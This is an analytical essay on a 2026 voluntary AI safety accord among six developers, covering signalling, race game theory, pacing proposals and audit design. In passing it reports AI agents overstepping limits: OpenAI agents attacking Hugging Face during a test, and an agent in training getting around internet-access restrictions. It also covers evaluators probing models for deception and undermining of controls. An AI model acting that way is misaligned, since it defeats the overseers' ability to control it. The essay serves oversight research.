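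If the report stays secret, as the accord allows, both companies pay only the $20 million fee, so both hire an auditor. A lenient auditor would also weaken the signal, because a damning report would be less likely. A careless company could also lower its expected cost by repairing its controls before the audit. An observer might then mistake it for a company that had always been careful, but the repairs would still make its models safer.

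In early December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they name these auditors, outsiders can compare their choices. A company that gives a demanding auditor full access reveals more about itself than one that hires a firm with no experience of testing AI.

Designating a board committee is easy, but the reports it receives could expose directors to legal liability later. Several signatories are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignored serious warnings. A written audit report makes it harder for directors to claim that they did not know. The directors therefore make it riskier for themselves to ignore bad news, provided that it reaches them.

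### Acts that cost more than a signature

Some signatories have taken steps that a careless company would be less likely to copy. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the tests and risks of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before others built similar models. In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

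Both acts have other possible explanations. Holding back Mythos Preview also advertised how powerful it was, and may have spared Anthropic some lawsuits. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors when it put off the offering, so it could afford to wait. The delay also followed a summer of bad publicity, which would have given even a careless company a reason to appear cautious.

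A costly signal also reveals only what a company intends, and a company with good intentions may still misconfigure a test environment.

Intentions can also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply to companies. The first, called the power shift problem, is that a loss that seems large today may be trivial to someone with far more power. A company might accept outside audits now and drop them once it has a superintelligent model worth much more than its reputation.

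The second problem is type shift. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's character stays the same, but a company may replace its chief executive, and success may change what the current one wants. The signatures are therefore weakest as evidence of how the companies would behave when superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, might exist.

### What each audience can learn

The six companies addressed the same text to audiences with different knowledge and interests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn in the CSET brief that signals sent at the same time can contradict one another. On the day of the signing, for example, Trump promised never to stifle AI while Amodei warned of its risks.

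Rival developers could learn which obligations their competitors are willing to accept in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, as Eastland noted, so their signatures revealed little. Zuckerberg and Huang had played down the danger of runaway AI, which makes their support for outside auditors more informative. None of the signatures is a promise to slow down. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says companies could plausibly take Trump's signature as a hint that federal antitrust enforcers would not act against them. The signature gives them no legal protection if enforcers do act.

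Employees need the accord less as evidence because they can see how their managers respond to safety warnings. But they can use it as leverage by reminding managers what the company promised. Job applicants are easier to mislead because they see the signature before they see the company from the inside.

The threat of resignations may put some pressure on the companies to keep the promise. In September, a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* presents it as odd that a junior researcher's departure set off such a debate, since others had made the same claims for years. Part of the reason may be that someone who resigns gives up much more than someone who signs a statement. Coxon's resignation suggests that he meant what he wrote, though not that he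 was right.

Investors can compare the accord with a company's prospectus, where leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. This warning is better evidence of what the company fears than the accord's general wording. It does not prove that Anthropic is careful, because a careless company would list the same risks to protect itself in court. Investors could be misled if they assumed that a signatory was less likely to have another break-in.

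The accord is meant to reassure the public, and it shows that the companies accept responsibility for preventing unintended hacking. They want customers' trust for commercial reasons, but Mehta also told WBOI that many people at these companies are genuinely worried, partly because they have seen models that the public has not.

People could easily mistake a promised audit for one the company has passed. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations AI models targeted in the summer never noticed, so a few months without bad news does not prove safety. Prospect argues that both enthusiasts and prophets of doom proclaim AI's awesome power, and the accord's title may add to that impression.

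Members of Congress can infer that six large developers consider the four layers affordable. That would weaken a later claim that a law requiring the same steps would ruin the industry. Members might also conclude, wrongly, that the companies have already dealt with the problem. The companies, in turn, learned that Trump supports outside auditors. This was a noticeable change, since Eastland recalls that Trump had earlier dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax".

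The Chinese government may see a company's promise as a statement by the American state. Patell and Guest cite a study that found Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of US power. The President's signature beside the executives' signatures could strengthen that impression.

Officials in Beijing could take the accord as a sign that Washington is worried about losing control of AI, but they would be wrong to see it as American restraint. Two weeks before the signing, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The accord cannot give China that confidence because it doesn't limit development or give foreign governments a way to check the audits.

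### Heading off regulation or agreeing on a minimum

Commentators disagree about why the companies signed. Critics suspect that they wanted to avoid regulation. Marcus paraphrases the accord as "We agree not to be regulated", and Eastland describes it as an attempt to "sidestep new government rules". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

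In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how companies can pre-empt regulation by voluntarily improving their behaviour. Citizens in the model can influence the law, but only if they first pay the cost of organising and lobbying. Companies act before them and need to improve only enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost, which can be less than the resulting law would have required.

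Suppose that a strict AI law would be worth 25 points to the public and that the effort of campaigning for it would take away 10. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 15. If the companies make voluntary improvements worth 16, a law would add only 9, which is less than the effort of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 16, slightly more than after a campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

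In this model, companies therefore have to make real improvements to pre-empt a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found evidence that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation increased. But the public does much worse if it cannot tell how much the companies have improved. If people believe the accord is worth 16 points when it is really worth 3, they give up the campaign and lose 12. This is another reason the secrecy of the audits matters, since companies may be able to prevent a law by claiming improvements they have not made.

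Critics can also point to earlier lobbying. In May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump postponed an executive order that would have taken a tentative step towards government monitoring of the AI industry. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Sacks had phoned him to argue against the order, and by some accounts Musk and Zuckerberg had lobbied against it too. Musk and Zuckerberg signed the accord four months later.

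Supporters such as Zuckerberg see the accord as a shared minimum. A joint text can also create what game theorists call common knowledge, which six separate promises cannot. Each company knows that its rivals have accepted the same steps, and knows that they know it has too. This could help a safety manager whose colleagues object to an outside audit because no competitor has one. The accord could be useful in this way even if observers learn nothing from it about which companies are careful.

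The signatories' later actions fit this account. In December they agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026). But companies that wanted to keep regulators away would probably also want an industry body to set the standards.

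Supporters also argue that the accord gives lawmakers something to build on. Mehta thinks its measures might eventually become law, but not soon. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that state and federal draft rules already include internal controls and outside auditors. The accord therefore adds the industry's endorsement rather than a new idea. But not every supporter wants a law to follow. Basu took Sacks's praise for the accord as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

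The companies have not quieted demands for regulation so far, if that was their hope. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that a good outcome "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

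The six companies probably signed for different reasons. Two weeks before the signing, Amodei called for regulation of all American frontier developers, including mandatory transparency and outside audits, Nautilus reported. That is hard to reconcile with a wish to prevent regulation, but the reported lobbying by Musk and Zuckerberg in May fits the critics' account. A bill that made the four layers compulsory would test each company's motives better, because a company would give up more by supporting it than it did by signing the accord.

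## Whether a joint pledge can slow a race

A company can sign a pledge in good faith and still speed up because it expects its rivals to. Economists model such situations as games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Even a game with two companies shows when a joint pledge could slow a race.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two AI developers, companies A and B, can each either race or be careful, which means slowing down until their safety work catches up. The table uses invented points to show how good each outcome is for company A. Company B's points are the same with the roles reversed.

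| What A does | What B does | A's points in a prisoner's dilemma | A's points in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B is careful, racing earns A 4 points instead of 3, and if B races, it earns A 1 point instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful changes none of these numbers. Even if A were certain that B would keep its promise, A would gain a point by breaking its own.

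A penalty for breach could change the outcome. Racing always earns a company exactly 1 point more than caution, so the expected penalty must be at least 1 point to remove the incentive to race. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty for each detected breach must be at least 4 points, which is the highest payoff a company can get by racing. The accord sets no such penalty, and speeding up does not breach it anyway.

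Rivals can also punish each other if the game is repeated. Suppose the two companies play every year, and each stays careful until the other races, then races every year after that. A company that breaks its promise gains 1 point this year and loses 2 in every later year. It does better to keep the promise if, each year, the chance that the game will continue for another year is more than one in three. The threat doesn't deter a company that expects to win before its rival can respond, as the first developer of superintelligence might.

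The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here, a company facing a careful rival earns 2 points by racing and 3 by being careful, so if it trusts its rival, it prefers to be careful too. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability q, A earns 3q points on average by being careful and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, by racing. Being careful is at least as good when q is 50% or more. A pledge can therefore work without any penalty if it makes each company confident enough in the other.

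A pledge among six companies requires much more trust than a pledge between two. If a single racer would leave the careful companies with nothing, each signatory must believe there is at least a 50% chance that all five others will keep their word. That requires about 87% confidence in each of them, assuming they decide independently. The pledge can also fail if just one company has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. That company will race whatever the others do, and because the others know this, they do better by racing too.

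### Which version fits the industry

The two versions differ only in how much a company gains by racing alone. A better model attracts customers and helps to pay for the next one, which suggests that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' financial plans also support this reading. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, while the heads of both companies spoke in favour of pacing.

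The summer's incidents are the best evidence that the race is a stag hunt. OpenAI faced investigations and bad publicity over the attack on Hugging Face, and it stopped some of its own training. A worse accident could easily harm a developer more than its lead helped it. But other people might suffer most of the damage, and a developer counts that as a loss only if it pays for the damage or cares about the victims.

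*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this question with a model prompted by Amodei's essay on pacing. Two companies each continually choose a speed between zero and one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than a company's full speed. When the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's progress at a lower rate β.

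The outcome depends on how a single measure of the risk of disaster, the "effective hazard", compares with two cutoffs. An outcome is stable if neither company can gain by changing course alone.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. Both companies actually earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
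- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Two evenly matched companies then earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace and 0.345 if they race. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, less than it would by racing from the start, so it has no reason to slow down first. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would be stable at a much smaller hazard.

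The middle range resembles a stag hunt, because the companies can end up either pacing or racing, and both prefer pacing. If each company immediately sees what the other is doing, there is no prisoner's dilemma, since a company that cheats soon provokes its rival into racing. The dilemma can return when progress is hidden. In another version of the model, a company's new abilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating before anyone notices, and in the middle range pacing may fail if the delay is too long.

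AI developers do keep models internal before release, so this result is a serious problem for any pledge on pace. The problem may be even worse than Fudenberg and Koh's analysis implies. Their version with a delay assumes that a hidden AI model causes no risk until the company deploys it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. On the other hand, the analysis counts a disaster only as lost profit. Companies that also care about harm to the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

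*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which rivals race however large the catastrophe might be. If a competitor is about to launch an equally dangerous system, a company that holds back faces much the same disaster and also gives up the prize. This argument is strongest for a single, irreversible launch and weaker when companies can watch one another and change speed, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

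*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the opposite view, that racing is not in a developer's own interest. It argues that racing increases the danger, that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, the 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma are partly an illusion, and correcting developers' belief in them would do more good than a penalty.

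The six signatories probably differ on which game they are playing. Amodei has warned that uncontrolled agents could do enormous damage within a year, so racing alone should look unattractive to him. Huang and Zuckerberg are less worried, and Nvidia sells more chips when every developer is racing. Since one determined company can be enough to restart a race, the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption when judging a pledge without penalties.

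### Why more rivals and more information can increase the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

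A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, which has a 1/n chance, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

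The table applies their formulas to teams whose maximum capability μ is 1. It gives the probability that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

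The danger is greater with five teams than with two, and it rises with hostility between them. Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised that information about the teams' progress also increases the danger. A team that knows it has a large lead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut its precautions.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that secrecy makes pacing harder. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to a rival that cheats. Together, the two results suggest that companies should use the accord's regular meetings to learn whether their rivals are keeping their promises, but that learning exactly how close a rival is could make them less careful.

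The older model also assumes that a race has one winner. Several companies now sell frontier models, and a developer that falls behind may catch up within months, so the exact percentages are a poor forecast for today's industry. They would become more relevant if companies believed that the first to build superintelligence would keep its lead permanently.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for ways out of such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the stag hunt.

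- High trust raises q, the probability that the rival will keep its word.
- A large shared upside raises the 3 points that both companies get for being careful.
- Low exposure raises the 0 points of a careful company whose rival races.
- Low advantage reduces the 2 points that a company gets by racing alone.
- A large shared downside reduces the 1 point that each gets when both race.

Small changes in the payoffs can matter a lot. If a careful company kept half a point when its rival raced, perhaps because some customers stayed loyal, it would need to be only 33% confident that its rival would also be careful, instead of 50%. A large buyer such as a government could create that loyalty by buying only from developers that had passed an outside audit.

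The accord probably helps most with trust, since the executives have publicly accepted the same duties and will meet regularly. It does little to reduce exposure or advantage, because a signatory that delays a model for six months still loses sales to one that doesn't, and the others have not promised to wait.

Askell and colleagues also argued that liability, regulation and customers have made safety failures expensive in established industries. This is why, they said, drug companies do not usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from being first to market. They acknowledged that being first may not be a great advantage in AI, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Very rapid progress would make cooperation harder, since a short race gives companies little chance to reward or punish one another.

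### The proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", the year's first large public call for pacing AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). "Automated" refers to using AI to build better AI.

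The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). As Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

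OpenAI also endorsed that aim as a company, saying in a statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

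On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

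Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a similar call in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can do both, and Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
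2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take without slowing down. The second step requires rivals to act together, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support for legal reasons. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

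Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the essay, but Musk later weakened his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding them would lengthen the time that progress stays hidden, which makes joint pacing harder to sustain.

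On 15 September Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman answered that the President could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

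Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A slowdown would suit a leading company that wanted to keep its position, but Amodei's reasons for one can be sound even if his company would profit from it.

The executives signed the accord seventeen days after the essay appeared. The accord's external auditors are a weaker form of Amodei's first step. The signatories took the common standards from his second step, promising to discuss them at their meetings, but left out that step's limits on progress and all of his third step.

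In November, Amodei (2026) described the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as support for steps similar to embedded evaluation. He then outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as rules on the pace of frontier development in general. If the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, it makes sense to look to Congress for these limits, because a law can impose the penalty that a pledge lacks. A law would also avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

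Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that even the best current safety practice is far from adequate.

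### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, whether or not other companies did the same. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

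Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors moved ahead. Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for its safety work.

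Chris Painter of METR criticised the change in the same article, warning that danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm if there were no fixed points at which a company must stop. He also took the new policy as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. The newsletter Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

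Anthropic's explanation matches the bottom row of the payoff table, in which a careful company gets nothing because its rival races. The explanation is good evidence that a developer known for caution saw the race that way, although a company that only wanted to sell more models could have given the same one. The episode also shows that a company can withdraw a promise with little consequence. Anthropic faced no penalty, and the Seoul commitments did not prevent the change, even though on paper they still required the company to halt in some circumstances.

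A joint pledge would remove part of Anthropic's objection, because its rivals would have to stop too. Amodei's essay seven months later follows the same logic. He did not restore the old promise and asked for limits on progress only as part of an agreement among companies.

### The pauses companies did make

Developers nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026 without any agreement. Altman said in Axios in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had suspended for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

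Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta also delayed Muse. OpenAI then stopped much more of its work in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause covered all other training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

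These decisions are evidence against the bleakest models, in which nobody ever slows down. They are also more than words, because idle staff and computers cost money. One possible explanation is Fudenberg and Koh's third case, in which the risk is high enough that a leading company gains by slowing down for a while, whatever its rival does. A developer that has just lost control of its agents has an especially clear reason to stop, since further training could cause another incident for which it would take the blame.

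Still, most of the pauses followed a failure that the company had discovered in its own systems. The pauses of known length lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Amodei is asking companies to do something harder, which is to slow down before an accident, while their own models seem to be working, and for long enough to make progress in alignment. None of the 2026 pauses shows that a developer would do that while a competitor kept going.

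### Developers outside the accord

A pledge on pace would also have to deal with companies that had not signed it. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller laboratories could win customers from six slower rivals. Employees of the start-up Thinking Machines signed the July letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, who runs another start-up, Safe Superintelligence, but neither company signed the accord. A careful company with ten rivals to worry about instead of five would need about 93% confidence in each of them.

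In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, signed joint safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, set up internal safety bodies and be more open about what their models can do. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the pledge closely resembled the Seoul commitments. Like the accord, the Chinese pledge concerns how companies manage risk and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

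American supporters of pacing disagree about how much China limits their options. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On this view, American companies with a nine-month lead could spend up to nine months on safety before China caught up. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for this to work.

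Export controls could make that budget larger, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and protect an American monopoly. A Chinese official who believed this would have little reason to trust even a sincere American offer to slow down together.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to create a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel does not require either country to train fewer or weaker models.

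Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting despite the chip dispute and the sudden resignation of Huang, who had signed the accord for Nvidia, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

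BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Straits Times and Global Times accounts mention no such agreement, and it would fit poorly with Trump's remarks that day, so the claim needs better confirmation. Even if it is accurate, "guardrails" could mean anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to a limit on training, and only a limit on training would slow the race.

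## How anyone could check that the promises are kept

Verifying the accord could mean checking whether the promised bodies exist, whether a company's controls work, or whether its models are safe. A few documents, such as the auditor's contract and the board committee's minutes, would establish whether the bodies exist. Testing the controls takes an experiment. For example, an auditor could instruct a harmless agent to attempt a forbidden connection and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. Safety is the hardest to establish because it depends on what a model would do in situations nobody has tried.

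Under the accord, the external auditor only has to check whether the controls work. In December, the White House described the auditor's task more broadly, as "to monitor model safety", according to CNA. That would require studying the models as well as the controls. But the White House was summarising a meeting, and its statement does not amend the text the companies signed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

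Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which the accord does not require. Holland & Knight note that Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through its training and may notice problems that nobody thought to mention, while a visiting auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared.

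Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But Apollo is right about the timing, since OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test.

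Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams (reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord's promise of outside auditors alongside Amodei's earlier commitment. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the much narrower task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

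OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training.

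According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented these assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports his argument.

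These arrangements are not entirely due to the accord. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise months before the signing in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The exercise shows that Google and Meta can also give an outsider access to unreleased models when they choose to.

### The terms of an audit

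An audit's terms determine how much its result can be trusted, and the accord sets very few of them. The table compares the accord with two of the new arrangements. Details of the second come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | The accord | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
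| Who pays | Not specified | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether controls work as intended | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| What the auditor can see | Not specified | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
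| What the public can read | No report required | METR's findings, with some redactions | Findings on released models only, with some redactions |
| Who receives a bad finding | The board committee | Anthropic, and the public if METR publishes it | OpenAI, its board's safety committee and, in part, the public |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not rule out other business between the auditor and the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly, though Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so a harsh report might cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee. In an open letter described in Tom's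 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators said embedded evaluators should not have such ties.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It can afford this because donors support it, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a company still chooses who assesses it, so if a non-profit publishes something embarrassing, the company can invite a different one next year.

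*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people who move between auditors and developers observe waiting periods. OpenAI's programme includes such waiting periods and rules on conflicts of interest. One of the evaluators in the programme is Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to avoid conflict with that client.

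### Choosing the standard

The accord's auditor measures controls against what the company intended, so the company's own specification largely determines the result. Suppose an auditor plants 50 forbidden actions in an agent's work, and the company's monitor catches 45 of them, or 90%, within an hour. With that same result, the monitor passes if the specification requires it to catch 80% and fails if the specification requires 99%.

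Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's claims and also judge the company against relevant laws and the industry's best practice. The auditors, rather than the company, would choose the measures of success.

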